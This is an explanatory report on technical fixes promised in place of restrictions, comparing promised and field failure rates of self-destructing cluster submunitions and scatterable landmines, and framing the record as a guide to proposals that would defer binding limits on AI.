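# Technical fixes promised in place of restrictions: their track record and what it suggests for AI

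## What is a technical fix promised in place of a restriction?

Governments and industries facing a ban or a limit have often answered that engineering will soon remove the harm, so the restriction is unnecessary or can wait. The United States gave this answer in May 2008, while delegates in Dublin were negotiating a treaty to ban cluster munitions. These are bombs, rockets and shells that open in mid-air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosive charges (submunitions), some of which fail to explode and go on killing people after the war. The United States had stayed out of the talks, and at a press briefing on 21 May Stephen Mull, then an acting assistant secretary of state, said that a ban was impossible and that "technological fixes" would do more good. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) quotes Mull as saying the aim was weapons "no longer viable once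 the conflict is over". Nine days after the briefing, 107 countries agreed on the text of the ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty*.

People have promised technical fixes in place of restrictions on landmines, coal-fired power stations and cigarettes. Some proposals for artificial intelligence would likewise leave binding limits until later, in the hope that safety engineering will catch up. It is too early to know how that will turn out, but the older fixes have had time to succeed or fail.

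In this report, a promised fix is a technical measure, not yet proven in use, whose backers say it will remove a harm so that a restriction is unnecessary or can wait. A device that already works in thousands of factories is not a promised fix, even if the law requiring it is new. A restriction is a binding ban, cap, phase-out or condition on making or using something, so voluntary pledges do not count. A deferral is a decision to hold back, delay or narrow a restriction because somebody expects a fix.

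### Where the phrase comes from

Mull's phrase was more than forty years old. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined it in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). One of the earliest examples was air conditioning. Two days after the Watts riots in Los Angeles ended that August, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science adviser to suggest installing it in slum dwellings, since riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. In a second letter, he put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 homes. Weinberg admitted to a colleague that the approach was "superficial and possibly heartless", but thought it might work.

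Weinberg (1966) gave a fuller statement a year later in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, asking whether engineers could find devices that remove a social problem without anyone changing their attitudes, or at least make the problem easier to solve. One candidate was the intra-uterine device, which a woman has to decide on only once, whereas the pill requires a decision every day. Another was a safer car, which protects bad drivers without first having to reform them. Weinberg conceded to critics that such fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. In his view, they are best at giving slower social change time to happen.

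Deferring a restriction is also meant to buy time, but this bargain is less comfortable because the harm continues while engineers work on the fix. Whoever agrees to wait is betting that the fix will arrive, or that people will use the time to prepare another remedy.

The phrase has since become mostly an insult. *The political economy of technical fixes*, by Markusson, Gjefsen and colleagues, describes it as a dismissive label for quick and partial solutions, and asks why such promises stay popular. It examines the promise separately from the working system because making a promise has practical and political effects of its own. That separation is useful here because a legislature can shelve a bill as soon as it hears of a coming fix, and the bill stays shelved whether or not anyone builds the fix.

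### Four ways to tie a fix to a restriction

What happens if the fix never comes depends on how lawmakers or negotiators have tied it to the restriction. There are four common arrangements.

A government can promise to accept a restriction once a technical fix is ready. In 1998 Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, wrote to a senator that the United States would sign the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, by 2006 if it had found and fielded suitable alternatives by then, CBS News reported. *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* records Clinton giving a budget of $970 million for the search. But the promise was conditional, so without an alternative the United States did not have to sign.

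A restriction can exempt products that have the fix. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, negotiated in Dublin, does this. In the text held by the United Nations, its definition of a cluster munition excludes weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if they meet certain other conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms and be able to detect and engage a single target. It must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism, meant to explode a charge that is still live after a set time or a failed impact, and a self-deactivating feature that disables any charge that still hasn't exploded, usually because a battery runs out. These are all design features, and the definition sets no maximum number of duds, so a weapon can qualify on its specifications before anyone knows how it performs in war.

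A restriction can be set to take effect on a fixed later date, which gives engineers time to build the fix. In June 2008, the Pentagon adopted a policy that after 2018 US forces would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. It withdrew the requirement in 2017, before the deadline.

Finally, the activity can stop until somebody shows that the fix works. California has barred new nuclear reactors since 1976, pending a federal solution to the disposal of radioactive waste, according to the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020). The law requires a permanent disposal technology that someone has demonstrated and the authorities have approved, according to *Preemption*, a journal article on the court case that followed. The US Supreme Court let the ban stand, accepting that a state may protect itself against economic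 uncertainty. Four large reactors already under construction still entered service in the 1980s. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that nobody had deployed the disposal technology half a century after the law passed. The ban now faces pressure, and in September 2026 the state enacted a law ordering an assessment of whether new nuclear plants could help it reach zero-carbon electricity by 2045, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026).

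If no fix appears, the American landmines stay in the arsenal and the Californian reactors stay unbuilt. The engineering may be about equally uncertain in both cases, but a different party bears the consequences if the fix fails. The Californian ban and the Pentagon's deadline are examples of restriction first, where the restriction applies, or has a fixed legal date, before the fix has been proven. A deadline is weaker than a ban already in force, since whoever set the date can usually move it. An exemption is a mixed case, because the ban on the old product takes effect at once, but negotiators have narrowed it in advance to allow a product that may not yet be proven.

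### Five questions for every case

"Did the fix work?" is too blunt a question to compare a landmine with a power station. It breaks into five:

1. Did anyone build the fix at all?
2. Did it arrive on time?
3. Did its field performance match the promise?
4. Did enough people use it to matter?
5. Did the postponed restriction ever take effect?

A fix arrives on time if it arrives by the date its backers gave or, if they gave none, by the date the restriction would otherwise have applied. Its field performance is how well it works in ordinary use rather than in tests. A fix can arrive on time and perform well in the field but still change little, because the old product stays in service. Suppose an army fires 1,000 submunitions of a type that leaves 15% unexploded, or 150 duds. Engineers then produce a version that leaves only 1%, but the army has replaced just a tenth of its stock. The next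 1,000 submunitions include 100 new ones, which leave one dud, and 900 old ones, which leave 135. The total falls only from 150 to 136, even though the new version works as promised.

The fate of the restriction needs its own question because the answers to the other four do not determine it. Where a fix has arrived and works, the lack of a ban may harm nobody. In other cases, the public waited and got neither a working fix nor a ban. Sometimes a legislature lost patience and imposed the restriction after all, so the deferral allowed some years of harm but was not permanent.

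### Failure rates, and why 1% can be a lot

A failure rate is the share of units that do not work as promised. For munitions, it is the number of duds divided by the number of units used, where a dud is a munition that did not explode as intended and remains on the ground. If an army fires 1,000 submunitions and 50 fail to explode, the failure rate is 5%. A submunition that has deactivated itself may be less dangerous, but it still counts as a dud because it has not exploded and somebody has to remove it.

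Published failure rates for the same class of weapon can differ widely. The Congressional Research Service reports that some makers of the submunitions in US stockpiles claim failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists have frequently reported 10% to 30%. Soft ground, trees and the age of the munition all raise the rate. Both sets of figures call for some caution, since makers want to sell their weapons and clearance teams work where the duds are. Soldiers may be better witnesses because they have to walk over the same ground. Israeli soldiers told researchers for Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel’s Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon* that they had been trained to ignore the maker's figure of 5% for one American submunition, the M77, and to assume 15%. A single rocket carries 644 M77s, so it would leave about 32 duds at the maker's rate and about 97 at the rate the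 soldiers were taught.

A failure rate also doesn't show how many duds are left behind. The UN's mine action centre in south Lebanon estimated that Israel fired between 2.6 and 4 million submunitions in the 2006 war and projected an average failure rate of 25%, which gives between 650,000 and one million duds. Israel disputed the rate and put it below 10%, which at the upper estimate could still mean almost 400,000 duds. Both totals are estimates, and the centre had to guess, for instance, that a tenth to a fifth of the artillery shells in a press report were cluster shells. By January 2008 it had recorded 20 civilians killed and 172 wounded.

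If all four million of those submunitions had met the 1% standard, there would still have been 40,000 duds. Deminers had by then confirmed 38.7 square kilometres of south Lebanon as contaminated, so this would have meant roughly one dud for every thousand square metres, a plot about 30 metres on each side. That would have been an enormous improvement on what happened, but a farmer would still have needed a clearance team before ploughing. A promised rate is therefore little help in estimating the remaining harm unless we also know how many units will be used, and a lower rate may itself encourage commanders to use more.

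### Base rates and honest promises

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that had a given outcome, used as a starting point for a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian finds twenty promised fixes. Engineers built twelve of them. Eight of the twelve arrived on time, five of those also worked in the field as promised, and four of those five came into wide use. The base rate is then 60% for a fix being built, and 20% for a fix arriving on time, working as promised and coming into wide use. Backers of a new fix can correctly quote the larger number, and opponents can correctly quote the smaller. This is the main practical reason to keep the five questions separate.

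Forecasters want such a record because a legislator deciding whether to accept a fix has almost nothing to go on except the promise, which usually comes from the people who know the technology best. A base rate doesn't depend on their assurances. The forecaster starts from that rate and adjusts it, for example upwards if the new fix already works at pilot scale, or downwards if it depends on a discovery that nobody has made. With twenty cases the base rate is rough, and the choice of cases can bias it. Famous failures are easy to find, but a successful fix may be overlooked because it ended the argument so completely that no one remembers there was one.

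People can promise a technical fix in place of a restriction without lying. Mull told reporters that Washington was "deeply concerned" about the danger of cluster munitions, in AFP's *US opposes cluster bomb ban, backs 'technological fixes'* (2008), and may well have been sincere. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and sincerity doesn't make a dud any safer. Weinberg is the clearest example of a believer. Writing in 1966 as the head of a laboratory that was working on the problem, Weinberg had "little doubt" that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear-powered desalting plants would be built on many of the world's dry coasts, ending water shortages there without anyone having to use less. Weinberg proposed funding them with money the space programme would no longer need after the moon landing, and estimated that $4 billion a year would water enough farmland to feed ten million more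 people annually. Twenty years later the plants had not appeared on anything like that scale.

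## Did self-destructing submunitions reach the promised 1% failure rate?

Unlike Weinberg's desalting plants, self-destructing submunitions were built. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, found that at least 17 countries had produced them and at least 22 stocked them, although stocks of the older kind were far larger. Their study covers one model, the M85, which Israel Military Industries developed because American bomblets (small submunitions) left too many duds. Experts widely regarded the M85 as the best of its type, and most published claims put its failure rate below 1%. It was also the only self-destructing bomblet with documented combat use, in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006, and so the only one whose promised failure rate could be compared with its performance in the field.

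### How an M85 arms, strikes and self-destructs

A bomblet has to be safe to store and to fire from a gun. Inside an M85, the detonator therefore sits in a small slide, out of line with the striker that sets it off. The bomblet is armed once the two are in line, which takes several steps:

1. A time fuze in the nose of the artillery shell fires a small charge, normally 400 to 600 metres above the ground. The charge pushes 49 bomblets out of the back of the shell, and they keep its fast spin.
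2. The spin throws a locking pin outwards, which releases one of the two catches on the slide.
3. A ribbon on each bomblet unfurls. Its drag turns the bomblet nose down and unscrews the striker, whose point was the other catch.
4. The slide moves across until the detonator lies beneath the striker, and the bomblet is armed. The same movement drives a pin into a slow-burning powder train and lights it.
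5. On impact, the striker falls onto the detonator and the bomblet explodes.
6. If it does not explode, the powder should set off the detonator 15 seconds after it began to burn, usually five to seven seconds after impact.

Self-destruct (step 6) works only if the slide has moved the detonator into line (step 4). A faulty detonator also disables both the main fuze and the self-destruct mechanism, because they share it. King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that can go wrong before an M85 arms. In some of the duds they examined, a neighbouring bomblet had crimped the slot in which the slide moves. Others had lost their ribbons or been hit by fragments from a nearby explosion, and in some the spin had bent a part of the fuze. Self-destruct cannot prevent these failures, because it only works on bomblets that arm properly and then fail to explode on landing.

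### From the test range to southern Lebanon

British artillery fired 2,098 shells containing 102,802 M85s in Iraq in 2003, mostly around Basra. Commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, which would have meant about 760 duds. Knut Furunes, a bomb disposal expert who surveyed the area with a Norwegian engineer squadron, told King and colleagues that two or three duds per shell were normal, and sometimes there were four. That implies a failure rate of 4% to 8%, or 4,000 to 8,000 duds. Nobody kept systematic records, so this is only one expert's recollection, but it was an early sign that M85s failed more often than commanders had assumed.

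Norway owned the same bomblet and had set itself a failure limit of 1%. Earlier tests had found failure rates of 2.04% for the Norwegian stock and 2.3% for a British batch. When this became public, the defence minister ordered a larger trial. In autumn 2006, gunners fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85s onto a flat field of sand and gravel, where sensors recorded every explosion. They left 104 duds, or 1.11%. The rate was 0.92% with the lower propellant charge and 1.47% with the higher one, because a faster shell also spins faster and puts more strain on the bomblets. British and Israeli guns with longer barrels can use an even higher charge.

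The sensors also showed that self-destruct caused only 26 of the explosions. Without the mechanism there would have been 130 duds, a failure rate of 1.38%, so it removed a fifth of them. The impact fuze nearly always works on hard gravel, so the back-up is rarely needed. The back-up could have worked in 35 cases in the whole trial and did so in about three-quarters of them, much as in earlier Norwegian tests. It would presumably have detonated many more bomblets on soft ground, where more fail on impact. But 35 cases are too few to establish how reliable it is, and a back-up that fails one time in four would also leave more duds on soft ground.

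Israel had not released its firing data for Lebanon, so the researchers relied on a clearance team's search of strike sites. The team searched on and below the surface, plotted the duds, and used empty casings and other shell parts to work out how many bomblets had landed. The results were clear at three sites.

| | M85s | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 2003, British assumption | 102,802 | not recorded | 0.74% |
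| Norway 2006, lower charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norway 2006, higher charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon 2006, site CBU 804 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon 2006, site CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon 2006, site CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The sample is small, since the 12.2% comes from one shell and the results for all three sites come from eight at most. The researchers had verified 19 M85 sites and studied six in detail. At the other three of those six, they could not establish how many shells had landed, although the duds were too dense for a 1% failure rate to be believable. A more serious problem is that clearance organisations had reported the sites because they had found duds there, so a strike in which every bomblet exploded would never have entered the sample. At another site the Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance charity, estimated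 only 1.5% to 3%, though this followed a brief visit and the group expected a full search to find more. The Norwegian government, which paid for the study, was not neutral either, because it was leading the push for a treaty.

Even so, biased selection can hardly explain the gap. At a 1% failure rate, the three shells at CBU 805 would have left one or two duds, but the searchers found 17. The researchers also counted conservatively, leaving out shells that had failed to open properly. Including those shells raises the rate at CBU 601 Alpha from 12.2% to 25%. The conditions weren't difficult either, since most of the ground was hard and the Israeli crews were under little stress. At these sites, the M85 failed about ten times as often as on the Norwegian range, though the study gives no average for the whole war and nobody has a reliable one.

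The self-destructing submunition still failed much less often than the older American bomblets used in the same war. King and colleagues could not say how much of the difference was due to the self-destruct mechanism, because the two weapons also differed in age, design and quality of manufacture.

### Counting only the armed duds

Some manufacturers and governments reached a figure below 1% by counting only the duds that had armed, a measure called the "hazardous dud rate". King and colleagues give an example in which 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, a failure rate of 7%. If only 35 of those duds are armed, the hazardous dud rate is 0.7%, and the weapon meets a 1% limit.

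In a February 2007 letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, Israel Military Industries quoted a hazardous dud rate of 0.06% for the M85, counting only duds that were armed. The company compared this with the rates of 20% to 40% that the United Nations had reported for American bomblets, but those figures appear to have included all duds. In Lebanon, about half of the M85 duds from shells that had opened normally were armed. Counting only those gives a rate of around 5%, some 80 times the figure in the letter.

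The measure is flawed because unarmed duds can still explode. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tested the ones left over from the 2006 trial, expecting to confirm that they were harmless. Its engineers put 133 of them in cement mixers for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling and transport, and 32 (24%) exploded. These were 18 of the 93 M85s (19.4%) and 14 of the 40 DM1383s, a German model (35%).

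Half an hour in a cement mixer is a harsh test, and only 2.4% of the M85s went off when the engineers dropped them 12 metres onto a steel floor. An unarmed dud is probably less dangerous than an armed one, but people do handle duds. At one of the Lebanese sites, a boy had reportedly carried an M85 about 250 metres to the village rubbish dump. Clearance teams also have to find and destroy every dud, armed or not, so the ordinary failure rate is the better measure of the work left behind.

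American law has a similar problem. Since 2010, annual spending laws have barred the transfer of cluster munitions abroad unless their submunitions "after arming, do not result in more than 1 percent unexploded ordnance", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Read literally, the limit does not count submunitions that never arm, which made up 95 of the 104 duds in the Norwegian trial.

### Why the treaty gave self-destruct no general exemption

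In 2007, governments were discussing cluster munitions in two forums. One was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. Germany proposed a CCW protocol that would have ended the use of cluster munitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more. Members negotiated in 2008 and 2009 without agreeing on a text. The Congressional Research Service reports that members tried again with a new draft in 2011 but failed to agree at their review conference that November.

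The other forum was the talks that Norway had started out of frustration with the CCW, which ended in Dublin in May 2008. Britain wanted a treaty that banned only submunitions without a fail-safe mechanism. Other governments wanted to combine self-destruct with a maximum failure rate, such as 1%. King and colleagues wrote their study for this dispute and opposed both proposals. Besides citing the dud counts in Lebanon, they argued that the M85 was about as well made as such bomblets get, so an exemption would also cover cheaper designs that were likely to do worse.

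They also doubted that anyone could enforce a 1% limit. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, a test of 10,000 bomblets must leave no more than 83 duds. Few armies run tests on that scale, and most keep the results secret. Even a successful test would establish the rate only for the ground, propellant charge and age of ammunition tested. Inspectors would have to repeat the test in mud, snow and olive groves, and dig out the duds each time.

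An exemption might also have led to more use. Human Rights Watch concluded after the Iraq war that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces into using the M85 with less care. Self-destruction also does not protect people from the initial attack, which scatters explosives across an area whether or not any bomblets fail.

The practical argument for an exemption was that it might have brought in some of the military powers that stayed outside the treaty, and that even a 10% failure rate is a large improvement on 25%. The CCW draft also failed, so nobody knows how many people a weaker rule with wider membership would have protected.

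Under Article 2(2)(c) of the Dublin text, a weapon with self-destructing submunitions is excluded from the ban only if it also meets the other four design conditions described earlier. The article's stated purpose is to avoid indiscriminate area effects as well as the risks from unexploded submunitions, which explains why it limits the number of submunitions in a weapon and requires them to find a target.

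The M85 fails all five conditions. The shells used in Lebanon held 49 bomblets, when the limit is fewer than ten, and each bomblet weighed 292 grams, when the minimum is more than four kilograms. The bomblets could not detect a target, their self-destruct mechanism burned powder rather than working electronically, and they had no electronic self-deactivating feature. Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch defended the stricter approach shortly after the Dublin talks, in Common Dreams' *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter US* (2008). He thought a 1% rate might be possible in perfect laboratory conditions, but said that after every use of cluster munitions people heard that failure rates had been "higher than anticipated".

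### The American deadline

The United States had promised 1% before the treaty talks began. In 2001 William Cohen, then secretary of defense, ordered that submunitions entering full production from fiscal year 2005 should have a dud rate below 1%, according to Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock*. The order allowed waivers for new submunitions and exempted those bought in earlier years, so it did not prevent the use of the army's existing stock.

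The Army planned to improve some of its old shells, including the M864, which holds 72 bomblets. The shell's dud rate was 14% according to Army figures from 2000, but 3% according to a Pentagon report to Congress. Human Rights Watch could find no explanation for the lower number. For fiscal 2005 the Army asked for $42.2 million to refit 11,400 of these shells and bring the rate below 1%. It received $17.9 million, and the following year it asked for only $5 million. By July 2008 manufacturers had not met the Cohen standard, Common Dreams reported.

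The policy of June 2008, introduced a few weeks after the Dublin agreement, was much stricter. It covered use as well as purchases. Through 2018, a senior regional commander had to approve any use of munitions that exceeded the 1% limit, and after that no commander could waive it. The policy led the Army to decide in December 2008 to stop buying a submunition warhead for its guided rocket, the GMLRS, because up to 5% of the submunitions failed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The replacement, the Alternative Warhead, has no submunitions. It is a single charge that throws out tungsten fragments, so a failure leaves one unexploded warhead instead of many bomblets. In fiscal 2024 the Army planned to buy 4,896 of the standard version.

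The Air Force also bought the CBU-105, a bomb that met the 1% standard. But around 80% of American cluster munitions were in the Army's artillery stockpile, and most of those shells had no replacement ready. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan cancelled the deadline on 30 November 2017, thirteen months before it would have taken effect. The new policy keeps old munitions in service, with no end date, until there are enough better ones to replace them, and commanders can approve use of the old ones in extreme situations.

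Shanahan also changed the standard for new weapons. They could qualify either by leaving no more than 1% of submunitions unexploded or by having "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds. These features had to include a way of making a submunition inoperable within 15 minutes of arming, according to the Reuters story *U.S. military to indefinitely delay ban on cluster bombs*. The Pentagon could therefore approve a weapon based on its design even if it missed the 1% target. According to the memorandum, the Pentagon was giving up its deadline partly because years of budgets had "under-invested in replacement systems".

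The military reasons for keeping cluster munitions do not depend on the dud rate. A single shell can hit troops or vehicles spread over a wide area, even when their exact positions are unknown, so an army needs fewer guns and aircraft. In 2008 a State Department official said that in some cases these weapons provided up to half of the Army's and Marines' tactical indirect fire. American officials have also argued that armies without them would cause more destruction by firing massed barrages of ordinary shells and rockets. In 2017 the Pentagon was particularly worried about a war with North Korea. It told reporters that withdrawing the old stocks would create a "critical capability gap" and risk greater military and civilian casualties, according to Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*.

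This is a serious argument for having the weapon, and it was just as strong in 2008, when the same department set the deadline. It is a much weaker explanation of why nine years of work had produced so few replacements.

### The old shells go to Ukraine

In July 2023, Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery ammunition, and the United States had hundreds of thousands of unreplaced cluster shells available. The Biden administration announced the first transfer on 7 July and sent more shells, as well as missiles carrying submunitions, over the following sixteen months. The shells' failure rate exceeded the 1% limit in American export law, so the administration used a power in the Foreign Assistance Act to waive that limit, according to the Congressional Research Service.

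Colin Kahl, then under secretary of defense for policy, said five Pentagon tests between 1998 and 2020 had shown that the shells' dud rate was below 2.35%. Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025) gives a range of 2% to 14% for American bomblets of this generation. Firing 100,000 M864 shells would release 7.2 million bomblets, leaving about 170,000 duds at 2.35% and about a million at 14%.

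The US government had a reasonable answer to this. The duds would fall on Ukraine's own territory, so the Ukrainian government had good reason to be careful. It promised in writing not to fire the shells into populated urban areas, and it agreed to record where it used them and clear those places later. Russia had probably scattered tens of millions of bomblets there in the first year of the war, by Kahl's estimate. None of this made the shells more reliable, and in 2023 the United States was supplying weapons that its own forces would no longer have been allowed to fire under its 2008 plan.

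### The ban and the new shell in 2026

Treaty members have largely kept to it. By 2026, 42 of them had destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions and 179 million submunitions, and no member had any declared stock left, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the Cluster Munition Coalition's annual survey. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), which covers the same survey, reports no confirmed use by a member since 2008.

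Support for the treaty has weakened somewhat, though. Lithuania became the first country to leave when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Before parliament voted to withdraw, the defence minister told it that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. Vanuatu joined that September, bringing the membership to 112. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty, and Russia cast the only other vote against it. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which are not members, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

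The survey counted at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, one of its highest annual totals. Attacks caused 946 and leftover duds caused 117 (Mines Action Canada, 2026), so even a perfect self-destruct mechanism could have prevented only the casualties from duds. The mechanism looks more valuable over a longer period, because duds caused three-quarters of the more than 24,800 casualties documented since the 1960s, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). Duds from the present wars will also injure people for decades.

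The Pentagon has found a shell that it says complies with its policy. In September 2025 it signed a three-year, $210 million contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a 155 mm cluster shell called the XM1208. This first large order came about twenty years after the date in Cohen's memorandum and nearly seven years after the cancelled deadline. The shell's design began at Israel Military Industries, which had promised a safer weapon after the criticism of Israel's bombardment of Lebanon in 2006. Responsible Statecraft's *New US cluster bombs pose 'severe, foreseeable dangers'* reports that the Army wants American factories to be able to make at least 30,000 a year.

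The XM1208 holds nine bomblets, each with 1,200 pieces of tungsten. They explode in the air, so soft ground should matter less than it did for the M85, which needed a firm landing. Nine bomblets is within the treaty's limit of fewer than ten, but the treaty exempts only submunitions that seek out a single target. The U.S. Army wants the shell for "imprecisely located enemies within an area", according to its notice to manufacturers, so the ban would still cover it.

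The claimed dud rate is again below 1%. An Army spokesman told The Intercept that the shell had passed the required tests, but there are no public figures for its failure rate in the field, even though photographs suggest that Israel has recently fired it in Lebanon. The smaller number of bomblets is a more dependable improvement than the promised rate. A thousand M864 shells contain 72,000 bomblets and would leave about 1,700 duds at Kahl's 2.35%. A thousand XM1208s contain 9,000, which would leave 90 duds at 1% and 900 if they failed as often as the M85 did in Lebanon. Even at the higher rate, the total would fall, provided gunners did not fire many more shells to make up for having fewer bomblets in each.

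The new shell will only help if it replaces the old ones, and those are still being supplied for use in war. Handicap International reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. One of the companies involved is in Bulgaria, a member of the treaty.

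## Did self-destructing landmines, and the promised substitutes for mines, work out?

Unlike a submunition, which is meant to explode when it lands, a landmine is designed to wait for somebody, so it can kill a farmer decades after a war. The US government offered two technical fixes for this. In April 1996 William Perry, then secretary of defense, told an audience at Georgetown University that anti-personnel mines were "a terrible weapon". He said the armed forces were converting to self-destructing mines as an interim step and would give up mines altogether once they had found a replacement, as Kozaryn reported in *DoD Plans to Use Self-Destructing Land Mines* (1996).

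The self-destructing mines already existed, and American forces had scattered about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, their first large use in combat. But the Pentagon's reliability figures came from test ranges, and it was 2002 before government auditors published a comparison with what clearance teams had found in Kuwait.

### How a mine disarms itself

American forces scatter these mines from aircraft, artillery shells or launchers on vehicles, and most of them lie on the surface. Many systems mix two kinds. The antitank mines stop vehicles, and the anti-personnel mines among them stop soldiers from clearing a path. The Army's 1998 field manual describes what happens to a mine after launch. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), the auditors' study for Congress, quotes the passage:

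1. The mine receives two signals at launch, one usually physical (such as spin) and one electronic. The electronic signal also sets the self-destruct time, normally 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days.
2. A safety delay gives the mine time to come to rest.
3. A self-test checks the circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail it and explode at once.
4. The remaining mines are armed and will explode if a victim triggers them.
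5. A mine that nobody has triggered explodes when 80% to 100% of its set time has passed. On the 4-hour setting, the first ones go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes.
6. If a mine is still there after that, its battery runs out within 90 to 120 days. The fuze needs electricity, so the mine should no longer respond to a victim. The M85 had no such back-up.

Governments wrote this design into law in May 1996, in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under its technical annex, no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as mines after 120 days. Hand-laid mines don't have to self-destruct or self-deactivate if the army fences, marks and guards the minefield. Governments could also take up to nine years to make existing stocks comply.

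These limits are loose. The United States scattered 27,967 anti-personnel mines in the Gulf War. The protocol would have allowed about 2,800 of them to fail to self-destruct and 28 to still work after four months. Like the American export law on cluster munitions, the annex also leaves out anything that never armed.

### Twelve duds expected, 1,977 found

The Pentagon claimed far higher reliability than the protocol required. It told GAO that 99.99% of its mines destroyed themselves and that the battery back-up was more than 99.999% reliable. It based both figures on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years, which left no live mines behind.

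At a failure rate of 0.01%, the 117,634 mines that the services reported using in 1991 should have left about 12 duds. After the war, Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, around Al Jaber airbase. CMS reported finding 1,977 American mine duds there, which is 1.7% of all the mines the services said they used. If both counts are right, the overall failure rate was at least 1.7%, because any duds in the other six sectors or in Iraq, for which nobody has comparable figures, would raise it.

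Army engineers had reason to expect duds, because the field manual passage that describes the timer also warns that 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct. That rate would mean about 2,400 to 5,900 duds from the Gulf War. The Army found a higher rate in its own tests of the Remote Anti-Armor Mine (RAAM), an antitank mine fired by artillery. A July 2000 study put the RAAM's dud rate at over 7% with the short timer and over 10% with the long one.

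In a letter to GAO, the Department of Defense objected to the use of the CMS figures, saying that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. Its best example was the RAAM mine. CMS reported 746 RAAM duds, but American forces had fired only 432 RAAM mines in the whole war. GAO could not resolve this discrepancy.

| Type of mine | Reported used | Duds CMS found | Duds as a share of use |
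|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, antitank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| ADAM (artillery, anti-personnel) | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| RAAM (artillery, antitank) | 432 | 746 | more than 100% |
| All types | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |
| All types except RAAM | 117,202 | 1,231 | 1.1% |
| Gator only | 116,770 | 1,046 | 0.9% |

Without the RAAM, the rate falls to 1.1%. The ADAM's dud rate of 43% is also hard to believe. American forces may have fired more artillery mines than their records show, or CMS may have mistaken other ordnance for them, although its report included photographs of duds of both types. Excluding both artillery mines leaves only the Gator, a cluster bomb dropped by aircraft, whose dud rate of 0.9% is still about 90 times what the Pentagon claimed.

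Some Pentagon experts suggested that American forces had used many thousands more mines than they reported. The records are poor enough that this is possible, but at the claimed rate of one dud in 10,000, it would take more than ten million Gator mines to leave 1,046 duds, and the United States had fewer than 700,000 in 1990. If the explanation were misidentification instead, it would have to account for about 99 of every 100 Gator duds. The Pentagon's project manager for mines had visited the clearance work in 1992 and thought that CMS was recording its finds thoroughly and accurately. The Army later used the same data to study what it would cost to clear duds. GAO asked the Pentagon for better figures, but it had none.

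### Failing to explode is not the same as staying live

The CMS count disproves the claim that 99.99% of mines destroy themselves in the field, but it does not show that nearly 2,000 mines could still explode if stepped on.

GAO reports a test of the Volcano, a launcher that scatters mines from a helicopter or truck, in which 66 of 564 mines (11.7%) failed. The failures included 24 duds that had never armed, six mines that exploded early and one that exploded late. Only one of the 66 was a dud that could still explode. A commander would care about all the failures, but hazardous duds matter most to a civilian walking through the minefield a year later, and one is too few to estimate their rate reliably.

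Tests of the Gator suggest that many of the Kuwaiti duds were mines that never armed. About 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground, but 3% of the surviving antitank mines and 5% of the surviving anti-personnel mines did not arm. If the same shares applied in 1991, about 4,000 Gator mines never armed. A mine that never arms may also never self-destruct. So the Pentagon's test figures and the contractor's count could both be roughly right, if the testers were counting live mines and the clearance teams were counting everything they had to destroy. But CMS found proportionally far fewer antitank duds than these tests would predict, so unarmed mines can't be the whole explanation.

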